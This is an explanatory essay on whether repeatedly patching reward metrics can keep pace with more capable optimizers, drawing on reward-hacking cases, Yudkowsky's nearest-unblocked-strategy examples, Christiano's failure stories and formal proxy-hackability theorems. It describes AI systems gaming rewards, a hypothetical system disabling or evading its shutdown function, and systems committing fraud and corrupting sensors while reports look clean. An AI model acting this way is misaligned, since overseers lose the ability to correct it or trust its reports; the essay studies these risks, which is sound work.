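# Whether repeatedly fixing metrics can keep pace with more capable optimizers

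## What it means for a metric to keep pace

A metric is a quantity people use to judge, pay for or steer work. Governments judge schools by test scores, regulators approve car models after an exhaust test, and AI developers train software by awarding it points. The quantity stands in for something harder to measure, such as educated children, clean air or a program that does what its users need. Whoever gains from a high score has a reason to raise it by any means that works, even if that does nothing for the underlying goal. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". When this happens, people who run a metric rarely abandon it. They fix it, and those who gain from a high score look for the next gap. Whether the fixes can keep pace depends on what "keeping pace" means, which one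 well-known case is enough to define.

### The boat race

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes an AI agent that OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a speedboat racing game. Most human players understand the goal as finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the others, but the game awards points only for hitting pylons along the route, not for moving around the course. The researchers assumed the score would reflect racing performance, so they included the game in an internal benchmark. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three pylons, timing each pass to the moment they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats, and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

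The *target* is what people actually want, here a boat that finishes fast. (In Goodhart's law, "target" means the measure itself, but here it means only the thing wanted.) The *proxy* is the measurable quantity that is rewarded in the target's place, here the points for pylons. An *optimizer* is any person, firm or AI system that searches for ways to score well on the proxy. An *exploit* is a way of scoring well on the proxy without serving the target, as the boat does in the lagoon. When an AI system uses an exploit, whether in training or later, researchers call it *reward hacking*. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the "proxy gap" as $\Delta = r^{*} - \tilde{r}$, where $r^{*}$ is the true value of a piece of behaviour and $\tilde{r}$ is the reward it earns. In the lagoon, $\tilde{r}$ is large and $r^{*}$ is about zero, so the gap is large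 and negative.

Rewarding only a win often doesn't work because a beginner never wins. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu, et al., 2026) gives the example of NetHack, a dungeon game whose final goal agents reach so rarely that rewarding it alone teaches them nothing. Researchers therefore train agents on the game's running score, and in a 2021 competition many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels killing monsters.

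### How training raises whatever the reward measures

Reinforcement learning, the method used to train the boat, works by trial and error. The agent acts, the environment returns a number called the reward, and a training algorithm makes the agent more likely to repeat behaviour that led to high totals and less likely to repeat behaviour that led to low ones. Over thousands or millions of rounds, the agent shifts toward the highest-scoring habits it has found. The reward is the algorithm's only measure of success, so if the agent is rewarded for hitting pylons, training makes it good at hitting pylons, and the designers' unwritten wish for a race has no effect.

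An agent's reward can reveal little about whether it is doing what its designers wanted. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small version of the game in which the boat moves one square at a time round a wall. Entering one of four arrow squares in the clockwise direction earns 3 points, and every move loses 1. The agent sees this reward but not a second score, the *performance function*, which counts clockwise moves minus counter-clockwise ones and so measures the intended behaviour. A full lap takes eight moves and earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 points. Stepping on and off a single arrow square earns 3 − 2 = 1 point every two moves, so it also earns 4 points in eight moves. The hidden score is 8 for the lap and 0 for stepping on and off.

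Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave a text version of this board to language models, with 50 moves per game. They trained models of 7 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) by a method that takes four attempts from the same starting point and reinforces those that did better than the rest. The visible reward settled at about +22 and the hidden score ended near 0, though the 14-billion run stopped short of convergence because of cost. The models found the shuffle at once, but none of the sampled attempts included a full lap, so the algorithm had nothing better to reinforce. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, drove full laps without any training on the board and averaged 24.07 visible and 48.42 hidden. Judged by visible reward alone, the trained models would have looked nearly as skilled as the larger one.

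### Spot patches and redesigns

Clark and Amodei suggested that agents might learn from human demonstrations or from human ratings of their runs, but they did not report fixing the score itself, so the rest of the boat example is invented.

Suppose the designers cancel the score of any boat that hits the same pylon twice within a minute. Circling in the lagoon no longer earns points, because the pylons there reappear in less than a minute. This is a *spot patch*, a change that blocks one known exploit but leaves the metric otherwise the same, so the boat still earns points by hitting pylons. After more training, the boat leaves the lagoon and settles on a longer circuit that passes a dozen pylons and takes seventy seconds, and it still never crosses the finishing line. Writers on AI safety call this new behaviour the nearest unblocked strategy, meaning the allowed behaviour most similar to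 the forbidden one.

The longer circuit is made up, but we should expect cases like it. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) explains why: in any task that has an end, bonuses that an agent can collect at every step may favour longer runs and late finishing. Dharna and colleagues recount a similar sequence that really happened. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the hiding team learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it forever across an unbounded floor. The researchers enclosed the floor and added a penalty for leaving it. Later the seekers learned to ride on top of boxes to get over the hiders' forts, and the hiders learned to push ramps out through the new walls.

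A *redesign* changes how or where the measurement happens and so removes a whole class of exploits. For the boat, the obvious one is to pay for net progress along the course and charge for going backwards. The theory behind this is older than the example. DeepMind (2020) classed the pylon points as a *shaping reward*, a bonus that helps a learner on the way to the real goal, and one that in this case changed which strategy was best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, had worked out when that can happen. A designer can safely add a bonus for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ if it has the form

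$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\Phi$, the *potential*, assigns a value to every state and $\gamma$ is a discount, at or just below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Take $\gamma = 1$ and let $\Phi$ be the distance covered along the course. A boat that leaves the 400-metre mark, swings out to 450 and comes back collects +50 and then −50. Every closed loop adds up to zero, whatever its size or timing, so the lagoon and the seventy-second circuit fail together. (On a track with several laps, the state has to include the number of laps completed, or an honest lap would add up to zero as well.) Ng and his colleagues also proved the converse: a bonus of any other form may make some worse strategy the best-paying one, unless the designer knows more about the task. Older mishaps fit the pattern. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) recalls a bicycle-riding agent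 from 1998 that earned reward for moving toward a goal, and rode in small circles collecting it without ever arriving.

Fixing the metric works on the small board. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026), a study of the different solutions a trained network can reach, trained ten well-behaved boats on the hidden net-progress score to use as starting points. It notes that an agent trained on the visible reward alone discovers the exploit by itself.

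That result is clean because the designers of a toy board can compute the target exactly. Leike and colleagues point out that in real tasks the performance function exists only implicitly, in the behaviour the designer hopes for. The theorem also preserves whatever the underlying reward favours, so a badly chosen prize for finishing would stay badly chosen. And it covers bonuses that stay fixed. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stresses that the classical guarantee assumes a potential that does not change over time, whereas designers now often revise the reward while the agent is still learning. Patching a metric during training is one such revision.

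Repairs are not always easy to classify as spot patches or redesigns. In an early experiment with the strategy game StarCraft II, agents learned to run out of the zone in which they controlled their troops, and the game's built-in player then took over and fought the battle for them. The researchers changed the boundary so that the built-in player could no longer step in. Dharna and colleagues observe that the researchers might have penalised the handover instead. That penalty would have been a spot patch. Changing the boundary comes closer to a redesign because it makes the handover impossible, though it does not fix other weaknesses in the simulator.

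### Three yardsticks

The *patch cycle* is the time from the first use of an exploit to when somebody closes it. If the boat starts circling on Monday, an engineer happens to watch a recording on Thursday, and the new rule goes in on Friday, the cycle is four days: three to notice the exploit and one to fix it.

Keeping pace could mean at least three things, and a designer can do well on one while losing ground on another.

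- **Remaining hack rate.** The *hack rate* is the share of attempts (or of tasks) in which an exploit succeeds. What matters is the rate that remains after the latest patch, once the optimizer has had a chance to respond to it.
- **Harm before the patch.** Exploits do their damage while they are open. A rough estimate multiplies the runs per day, the hack rate, the days in the patch cycle and the damage per exploited run.
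- **Blocked legitimate work.** Every rule catches some innocent behaviour. A boat that crashes, turns round and clips the same pylon again has done nothing wrong, and the one-minute rule wipes out its score anyway.

The remaining hack rate and the amount of blocked work can diverge, as in this hypothetical example. Of 1,000 recorded runs, 200 circle and 800 are honest, and each rule scores the same recordings.

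| Rule in force | Circling runs that still score | Hack rate | Honest runs wiped out | Share of honest runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| No pylon twice within a minute | 20 | 2% | 48 | 6% |
| No pylon twice in the whole race | 5 | 0.5% | 128 | 16% |

The one-minute rule stops 180 circling runs but also blocks 48 honest ones, a trade most designers would accept. Extending the rule to the whole race stops 15 more circling runs and blocks another 80 honest ones, which is worthwhile only if a successful exploit is more than five times as bad as a blocked honest run. Yet a report that gave only the hack rate would show steady improvement from row to row. Judging rules by that rate alone would ultimately favor one that rewards no runs at all, since its hack rate would be zero.

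The table also makes the patches look better than they are, because it tests them on recordings, which cannot adapt. A boat retrained under the one-minute rule may find the 70-second circuit, and the 2 percent figure would then be a poor guide to its later behavior.

It is also not always clear what counts as legitimate. Trainers of simulated two-legged robots commonly end a run when the robot's torso drops below a set height, mainly to save computing time and stabilize learning. When one group removed this cut-off, the robot immediately fell over and learned to propel itself on its hips, with its feet hardly touching the ground. Dharna and colleagues describe such cut-offs as filters that also suppress workable solutions, but in the same passage they call the hip-sliding an exploit. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the cut-off blocks a legitimate solution if the target is speed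 but a cheat if the target is walking. Measuring how much legitimate work a cut-off blocks therefore requires settling the target first.

### More capable, or merely more often

Pressure on a metric can grow when the optimizer becomes more capable and finds exploits it couldn't find before. It can also grow without any change in capability, when the owner runs more copies of the optimizer or runs it more often. Wang and colleagues combine the two when they warn that small flaws become systemic as models improve and deployment spreads, and they judge ad-hoc patches insufficient. The two are worth considering separately because they make patching harder at different points.

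More runs cause proportionally more harm. At 1,000 runs a day, a 20 percent hack rate and a four-day patch cycle, 800 runs hack the metric before designers fix it. At 10,000 runs a day, 8,000 do, and designers would have to close the exploit in under ten hours to keep the total at 800. More runs also make rare exploits more likely to be found. If each run has a chance $p$ of finding a particular exploit, the chance that at least one of $N$ independent runs finds it is $1 - (1 - p)^N$. With $p$ at one in 10,000, that chance is about 10 percent for 1,000 runs and a near certainty for 100,000. The true figure is probably lower because copies of the same system tend to try the same things. An exploit that many copies use also leaves many traces, which gives designers some help in detecting it.

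Capability changes $p$. Running more copies of an optimizer won't uncover an exploit that is beyond its skill, but a more skilled successor may find it on the first day. Keeping pace therefore depends on the *capability gap*, or how much better the optimizer is at finding exploits than the designer is at foreseeing or detecting them. A designer with better tools can narrow this gap even while the optimizer improves. Greater skill also doesn't always lead to cheating. In Çağatan and Zhao's test, Qwen3-235B-Thinking drove laps as intended without being told to. Its sibling without extended reasoning scored −9.06 on the hidden measure, but 21.96 once the prompt stated that the aim was to complete laps. A system that is better at finding loopholes may also be better at working out what people meant.

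People can fix a broken metric one exploit at a time, but keeping pace is harder. It means that as the optimizer grows more capable or runs more often, the people who maintain the metric can hold down the remaining hack rate and close exploits fast enough to contain the harm, without blocking a rising share of honest work. The evidence has to address whether they can do this, and how much it depends on whether they use spot patches or redesigns.

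## The case for patching and the case against it

People argued about whether patching could keep pace well before anyone tried to measure it, mostly in essays about AI systems more capable than those that existed at the time. Nearly everyone on both sides expects the first few patches to work, but they disagree about what happens as the optimizer improves.

### The argument that patching works

A car maker that learns of a fault after a handful of accidents recalls the model, changes the design and tests it again. Most engineering works this way, and a defender of patching expects metrics to be no different. Set out in steps, the argument is:

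1. When a proxy and its target come apart, people notice.
2. Once they notice, they can improve the proxy or ban the abuse.
3. The early failures are small, so each round of repair costs little.
4. A more capable optimizer does not change any of this.

It would follow that people can go on patching for as long as the optimizer improves.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay that mainly describes a catastrophe, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts steps 1 and 2 for a limited time and denies step 4. He argues that machine learning will become very good at raising whatever people can score quickly. A police force run that way would reduce complaints and raise the public's reported sense of security, eventually by hiding its failures and pressing citizens not to complain. For a while, though, he thinks people will spot such abuses, improve the measures and add restrictions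 case by case.

In a written debate in December 2022, he defended patching more firmly. He argued that researchers can almost certainly study reward hacking in the laboratory before it becomes dangerous, and can test remedies in ways that should carry over to the dangerous cases, because most remedies rest on an assumption that can be checked on a weaker system. For example, researchers can check whether they understand the internal workings of a model that cannot yet do much harm, or whether it can tell a test from real use. He was less sure about systems that behave well in training only to pursue other aims later. If that problem arises, he put the chance of studying it in advance at somewhat better than even.

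Christiano's opponent doubted that laboratory results would carry over. In the opponent's scenario, human supervisors, with help from an AI system, can judge plans that reach one day ahead, so the planning AI learns to avoid bad one-day plans. It then gains the ability to plan years ahead and recommends a bad plan with a much longer reach, which the supervisors approve. Christiano replied that whatever gave the planner this ability should also improve the AI that helps the supervisors, because in his proposed design the two AIs learn from the same data and share one network.

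That answer makes step 4 conditional. Patching keeps pace if the designer's tools improve along with the optimizer, and nothing in the exchange shows that they will. He also listed ways laboratory work could fail to help. Researchers might demonstrate the problem convincingly but win only a short delay before everyone carried on. Or training against human raters might remove misbehaviour only up to the level humans can catch, and failures would start again just above it.

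### The happiness example

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, set out the case against patching in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital. He imagines an AI system whose goal is to produce human happiness. At first it organizes files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. Encouraged, the programmers improve it and add computing power, so it can consider more options. After that, they catch each bad plan before it is carried out and add a penalty to the system's goal.

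| What the system plans | What the programmers then penalize |
|---|---|
| Give people heroin | Giving people heroin |
| Give people cocaine instead | Giving people any drug on the official list of prohibited drugs |
| Invent a happiness drug that is not on the list | Forcing any psychoactive drug on people |
| Build a separate machine to administer heroin | Machines in general forcing heroin on people |
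| Pay humans to administer heroin | Anyone giving people such drugs against their will, with room left for psychiatric hospitals |
| Run advertisements so that people take heroin voluntarily | AI systems persuading people to use drugs |
| Go back to taking out the garbage | Nothing, since all seems well |
| Alter brains to flood themselves with their own opiates, and look after the twitching bodies | Nothing, since the system can now prevent any edit |

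In Yudkowsky's notation, the system has preferences $U_i$ at round $i$, and the best option it can reach is $X_i$, which people find unacceptable. They add a penalty $P_i$, which gives new preferences $U_{i+1}$, and the system chooses an acceptable option $X_i^{*}$. When more options next become available, the best choice under $U_{i+1}$ becomes $X_{i+1}$, which resembles $X_i$ but is just outside what $P_i$ covers.

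Patching can look better than it is because the system behaves well for a while after each patch. Anyone who measured the hack rate then would find it near zero. Hacking returns only when capability grows, so a long record of successful patches is weak evidence of how the next, more capable version will behave.

Yudkowsky expects this pattern under three conditions. The system must be searching for whatever best serves its goal, so that when one route closes it may find a similar one. The domain must be so rich that nobody can list every act similar to a forbidden one. And the designers must be unable to state exactly what they value in that domain. Patching does end where these conditions fail, as in tic-tac-toe, chess and the toy boat race. In tic-tac-toe, a designer who forbids the centre square can check every other square and confirm that none serves the same purpose. In chess, the rules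 define exactly what counts as winning, so a strong program needs no endless list of forbidden moves.

This pattern can occur without an advanced optimizer. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, an essay by Grue_Slinky, describes how the mathematician George Dantzig, who invented the simplex algorithm for linear optimization, used it on an early IBM computer to plan his own diet. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more rounds he gave up and ate a common-sense diet. The algorithm had not improved between rounds, but Dantzig had described the problem badly, and a simple, thorough search was enough to keep finding absurd answers.

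In the early 1980s Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame played by humans. The rules required each fleet to keep some tonnage back as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships as tenders and swapped them with damaged ships at the front, which the rules allowed but players had done only in desperation. The directors slowed the swap from 1982. Lenat reported that the changes opened more loopholes than they closed. One was to have damaged ships sink themselves so they wouldn't reduce the fleet's agility. This is a real case of patches making things worse, though the evidence comes from the program's own designer.

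In a comment on Arbital, Christiano agreed with the logic of the happiness example but doubted its relevance. He called a system built to maximize something subject to ad hoc penalties "totally doomed", so he expected sensible people not to build one. Yudkowsky suspected that other designs would develop the same problem, because even a system that acts on people's approval might come to search a rich space for whatever gets the most approval. Practice has since departed from Christiano's expectation, because a developer who trains a model on a score and subtracts points for known cheats is using such a penalty. The trained model need not be a relentless maximizer, so Yudkowsky's first condition may hold only in part. But the training process does search, and it reinforces any cheat it samples that still raises the score.

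### Two sources of patch resistance

Arbital's companion entry *Patch resistance* defines a problem as patch-resistant if most simple solutions make it reappear somewhere else. Such a problem may still be solvable. The entry traces most alleged cases to one of two sources.

Instrumental convergence is the idea that almost any goal gives a system reason to do certain things, such as staying switched on. Suppose programmers write a shutdown function into a system that can modify its own code. The system deletes the function, because it can achieve more if nobody shuts it down. The programmers take away a million points for deleting or disabling the function, so the system writes another function that restarts it after each shutdown. They penalize operating after a shutdown, so the system builds a second one to pursue its goals while the first is technically off.

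The other source is the complexity of what people value. Programmers who want people to be happy reward smiling, and the system proposes to pin people's lips up with metal. The programmers then reward the brain states that have usually produced smiles, and it proposes heroin. They exclude artificial drugs, and it proposes a genetic change that makes bodies produce opiates. They ask for happiness caused by the events that naturally cause it, and it proposes to put everyone in a simulated world. A simple description can match a complicated wish in ordinary cases, but the outcome that fits the description best can still be very different from what people wanted.

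These sources need different remedies. A system that understood human happiness very well would avoid the metal pins, but it could still have a reason to resist being switched off.

Both examples are invented, and the entry's real evidence comes from the history of AI. Burglars and earthquakes can both set off a burglar alarm. Researchers once tried to capture this in logical rules: an alarm implies a burglar, an earthquake implies an alarm, and an alarm together with an earthquake implies no burglar. The rules conflicted, and researchers kept adding special cases to reconcile them. Causal models, which represent what causes what and how probable each event is, later gave all the right inferences from one compact structure.

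This history supports both sides. The endless special cases were a sign that researchers had the wrong structure, but finding a better one ended the patching. Yudkowsky worries that human values have no such compact core. Skill at mathematics seems to have one, since a system that could prove several of the hardest theorems could probably work out the rest. On this view, values consist of many independent parts, and getting one right does not help with the others. So he expects that a design patched until it works at one level of capability will probably break at a much higher one.

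### Learning what the patches were for

One proposal is to train a system to generalize from its patches. Suppose a cleaning robot hurries and knocks over a white vase, so its owners forbid it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one and a red one, and they ban those colours too. Under this proposal, the robot would learn from the whole list that it should not break any vase. The larger hope is that a system could learn from enough patches to infer restrictions on quite different subjects, such as not imprisoning small children. Even a ban on breaking white vases requires some learning, because it has to apply in every room and every light.

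The case for optimism about patching is that a general rule is often simpler than a list of specific ones. "Don't break vases" is shorter than a list of the colours of vase not to break, and a child scolded for breaking a white vase does not conclude that he may break blue ones. Image-recognition networks also regularly generalize to pictures they have never seen.

The proposal is weaker when the unintended rule is simpler than the intended one. If people reward a system by pressing a button, the rule "get people to press the button" fits every example they will ever give it, and it is much shorter than any account of what they value. The proposal came with a warning that the system might learn to manipulate the human. The Arbital entry adds that examples chosen by people are unlikely to cover every way a strategy can go wrong.

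The number of patches a designer needs depends on how broadly the system generalizes from each one, and more capable systems can generalize more broadly. In Çağatan and Zhao's boat test, one model read the aim in its prompt. Inferring an aim from a list of prohibitions is harder, but a more capable system is at least better able to do it. Even if it understands the aim, it may not act on it when an exploit scores higher.

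### Fixes that work and still fall behind

Christiano's own case against patching doesn't depend on the system misunderstanding anybody. In his 2019 essay it rests on a difference between kinds of goal. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try different messages and see which ones work. Someone who wants to help Bob decide whether a vote for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants cannot find that out by trial and error. From there the argument goes roughly as follows:

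1. Machine learning improves results on easily measured goals much faster than on the others.
2. Repairing a proxy is one of the others, since it means judging whether the proxy still serves what people want.
3. As the world grows more complex, this work becomes too hard for unaided human reasoning.
4. People therefore hand it to systems that themselves learn by trial and error, and those systems need an easily measured goal too.

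The repairs then have the same flaw they were meant to fix, perhaps over a longer timescale. Christiano adds that large-scale attempts at repair eventually meet the combined resistance of millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals.

*Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) is a story in which AI systems come to run factories, investments, defence and AI research, and people judge them by results because they no longer understand the work. Early on, some of the systems commit fraud. A financial adviser puts its client into a Ponzi scheme, a factory colludes with its auditors to report a great quarter, and in a war game defending drones let the enemy take a city while corrupting its communications so that all looks well. People fix each of these problems by penalizing the adviser for frauds discovered later, using corrected figures when an audit turns out to be wrong, and checking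 the city by satellite. The systems learn to avoid anything that people would eventually recognize as fraud.

Most of these fixes are redesigns rather than spot patches. The designers then audit the auditors and install cameras to watch other cameras. But machines design more and more of the world, including the sensors. Improving the sensors depends on people thinking of new ways to check, which was always slow and is now far too slow to keep up with the automated economy. Warnings multiply until nobody can tell the serious ones from the false ones. Eventually the systems compromise the sensors, destroy some of them and stop people who try to intervene, while every report still shows no problems.

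Christiano attached heavy caveats to his story. He thought it made alignment somewhat harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expected, and put it at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. In the story, the world goes from slightly strange to radically transformed in about three years. He thought this was fast, and found a slower transition much less frightening because people would have time to solve the problems. He also left out how much AI systems might help with alignment research. The story is therefore useful mainly as a counterexample to the idea that making a good enough fix each time guarantees keeping pace.

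People may also stop patching while they still could. *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) describes five ways in which a bad proxy becomes permanent: whoever gives it up first loses out to competitors, those who profit from it influence the regulators, the visible numbers keep improving so the harm stays debatable, society comes to depend on the systems, and the systems themselves oppose change. In one example, a police chief realizes that a cheap crime-prediction algorithm is biased but keeps it, because dropping it would probably raise the department's reported crime and damage the chief's career. On the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano described the end of this process as a world in which nobody can roll the changes back, because almost everyone who acts in it, including AI systems, does not want to.

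### Problems that patching hides

In Christiano's story, people lose sight of the problems only at the end. Some alignment researchers think patching itself hides them much sooner, because trial and error fixes only the problems people see. If a software executive paid developers to reduce the error messages on a dashboard, some might fix bugs while others made the program fail without a message, which would earn the same bonus. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, a standard method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, could have the same effect, since it rewards a mistake that raters overlook as much as a correct answer.

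There are also problems that nobody thinks to look for. A person might ask an AI system for a cheap fusion generator, receive one that works, and publish the plans without asking whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. Laboratory tests did not reveal the harm done by leaded petrol, which became clear only after decades of widespread use. Asking a second AI system what to worry about does not always help. A medieval lord watching an enemy prepare gunpowder might hear from one adviser that the powder will explode and from another that the preparation is a ceremony that grants visions, and he would have no easy way to tell who is right.

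A critic of this argument objected that it draws too sharp a line between cases where trial and error works and cases where it fails. A given method fixes some problems and hides others, and the open question is whether it fixes enough to meet whatever threshold safety requires. In an invented example, a system uses 100 exploits, and a round of training stops 60, hides 30 and leaves 10 visible. The visible count falls by 90 percent, but the true count falls by only 60 percent. The next round can work only on the visible 10, so even a perfect repair leaves 30. Patching helps here, but repeating it won't remove those 30 unless someone finds a new way to detect them.

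The argument's defender answered that companies will fix visible problems anyway, because customers complain and engineers file bug reports, so researchers should work on the rest. That may be good advice about what to research, but it doesn't show how much the companies' fixes achieve.

### Doubts about the catastrophe

Grue_Slinky objected that the argument in the first part of Christiano's 2019 essay had little evidence so far and little historical precedent. Grue_Slinky also found it unclear why easily measured goals should matter most among the kinds of work that machine learning might speed up unevenly, but called none of these objections decisive.

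The argument from history is the most serious of the three. Dantzig's contemporaries suddenly gained a powerful method for optimizing whatever they could express in numbers. They used it to build operations research, and when it produced an absurd diet, Dantzig noticed and stopped. Institutions have comparable safeguards. A company that cheats its customers too badly loses them to a competitor, a government that fakes its success can lose an election, and people leave badly policed towns. These checks work because an organization can fail without taking everyone with it. The pessimists reply that organizations have always hidden their problems, and survived doing so because none had the means to do irreversible damage. The record fits both readings because it contains no optimizer more capable than the people checking it.

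Christiano answered a similar question about easily measured goals by saying that machine learning mostly means trying many things and doing more of what works, which requires a quick way to tell what works. He conceded that this describes current methods and need not hold for every advanced AI system. Researchers now have many more examples of AI systems gaming their scores than in 2019, but a model that shuffles back and forth on a toy board is weak evidence that an economy could become impossible to steer.

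### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about whether exploits run out. They do on a board small enough to search, and a good enough redesign might end them elsewhere, as causal models removed the need for special-case rules about alarms. Yudkowsky expects new exploits whenever a system becomes able to conceive of more options. If he is right, the hack rate will fall after each patch and rise again with the next, more capable system, even if nobody changes the metric. Even if the number of exploits is finite, there may be too many to fix when people have time for only a few rounds of patching. Theorems on repairing a proxy can settle whether exploits run out in idealized cases, but not in domains where nobody can list all the options.

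A long list of exploits is manageable if each one can be spotted early. Christiano expected most ways of corrupting sensors to pass through intermediate stages that a weaker AI system could recognize. Those who think patching hides problems expect it to remove those stages. People also disagree about whether automation makes cheating easier to see. Clarke pointed out that people who tampered with CompStat, a police system for tracking crime figures, eventually got caught, and he expected tampering by machine-learning systems to be harder to catch. A commenter replied that researchers can inspect a neural network more closely than a human brain, so replacing individual officials with AI systems need not hide anything, but conceded that replacing a whole institution with a single system probably would.

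The capability gap depends most on whether the designer's ability grows. In his 2022 debate, Christiano expected that whatever improves the supervised system would also improve supervision. He was less optimistic in his 2019 essay, where he argued that "immune systems", his term for efforts to suppress AI systems that seek influence, work only while the suppressor understands more than the system it suppresses. If AI systems come to understand more than people do, people will have to automate the suppression, and the automated suppressor could also come to seek influence. In a recorded talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he thought the most likely dangerous scenarios were ones in which very few humans understand the most important domains. Other researchers are more hopeful, and expect a moderately trustworthy AI system to help people build a more trustworthy one. That would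 narrow the gap if people could check its work, including its proposals for checking AI systems.

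## Mathematical results on repairing a proxy step by step

Several groups have proved what repairs to a proxy can and cannot achieve. They describe a system's behaviour as a *policy*, a rule for what to do in every situation, and give each policy a true score, which measures the target, and a proxy score. A repair changes the proxy scores so that the policy with the highest one is no longer a bad policy.

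### Why one perfect patch is rarely available

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues asked when a proxy is safe no matter how anyone optimizes it. They call a true reward and a proxy *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi'),$$

where $J_1$ is a policy's expected total on the true reward and $J_2$ its expected total on the proxy. In words, the proxy ranks $\pi$ above $\pi'$ and the truth ranks them the other way round. If no such pair exists, the proxy is *unhackable*, and a higher proxy score can never come with a lower true one.

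Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much. A small change in what the owner values can also make a proxy hackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 point for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (true value 2.5) above cleaning the kitchen alone (true value 3).

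Here the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. The main theorem concerns robots that can also act at random, for instance by tossing a coin to choose a room. If a set of policies includes all the small variations in these probabilities around some policy, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy in the set exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same score, which makes it useless.

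For example, suppose a robot chooses among three cleaning plans with true scores of 0, 6 and 10 and proxy scores of 0, 5 and 10. The proxy ranks the plans correctly, but a robot that picks the best plan 55 percent of the time and the worst plan otherwise averages 5.5 on both scales. That is higher than the middle plan's proxy score of 5 but lower than its true score of 6. The only way to remove every such reversal is to give the middle plan a proxy score of exactly 6, which makes the proxy a copy of the target. Skalse and his colleagues also proved that it doesn't help to consider only policies that score close to the best, or only policies that act almost without randomness.

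This means a designer cannot close every gap by patching unless the proxy becomes a perfect copy. But the definition counts a reversal of half a point as heavily as a disaster, and it includes pairs of policies that no training run would visit. Skalse and colleagues themselves call the definition "arguably too strict". They note that a good behaviour with a low proxy score does little harm if the optimizer never finds it, and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked.

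For a finite list of policies, such as all the policies that never act at random in a small environment, the same researchers concluded that there is always a proxy that is unhackable, not constant and not a mere copy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by requiring that the policies not all lie on one line when each is plotted by how often it visits each situation and takes each action. Two policies always lie on one line. If one is truly better, a proxy that ranks them correctly is a copy, one that ranks them wrongly is hackable, and one that ties them is constant.

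The proof of this guarantee starts from the true reward and gradually alters it until two policies tie. A designer who had the true reward wouldn't need a proxy, so the theorem shows that a safe proxy exists but doesn't give a procedure for reaching one by repair.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use a looser standard. They count an optimized policy as reward hacking only if its true score is lower than that of a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving. A proxy can contain many small reversals and still meet this standard.

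### How often updates must come

A designer who can't write a perfect proxy can revise an imperfect one as the system acts. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes when this is enough. In its model, a person cares about several features of the world but can include only some of them in the proxy. Because resources are limited, raising one feature eventually lowers another. Under fairly general conditions, optimizing any fixed proxy of this kind eventually makes the person worse off, without limit. The paper therefore lets the person check the state of the world at regular intervals and then keep the proxy, replace it or switch the system off.

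Without further assumptions, the best guarantee comes from switching the system off immediately, because in the worst case it raises the proxy slightly while doing enormous damage to everything else. The analysis therefore assumes an *efficient* system, which never wastes resources and takes them from features outside the proxy only to raise features inside it.

The person must also choose the right features each time. The measure for this is *sensitivity*, or how much the person's wellbeing rises per unit of resource spent on a feature. For a feature at level $s_i$ it is

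$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i},$$

where $U$ is the person's utility and $C$ the use of resources. The proxy should contain the most sensitive features at that moment. Within some neighbourhood of the current state, an efficient system that raises this proxy also raises true utility.

Let $\varepsilon$ be the fastest rate at which the system can change the world and $\delta$ the time between updates. The system can then change the world by at most $\varepsilon\delta$ before the next update, and improvement is certain if every state within that distance of the current one lies inside the safe neighbourhood. If the system becomes ten times faster, the person has to update ten times as often to keep the same guarantee.

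The researchers illustrate their model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. Utility is the sum of the four levels, and their squares may add up to at most 100. Suppose the system begins at invented levels of 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total utility of 16. Sensitivity is $1/(2s_i)$, where $s_i$ is the level of attribute $i$, so it is 1/2 for revenue and engagement and 1/14 for the other two. The proxy should reward revenue and engagement.

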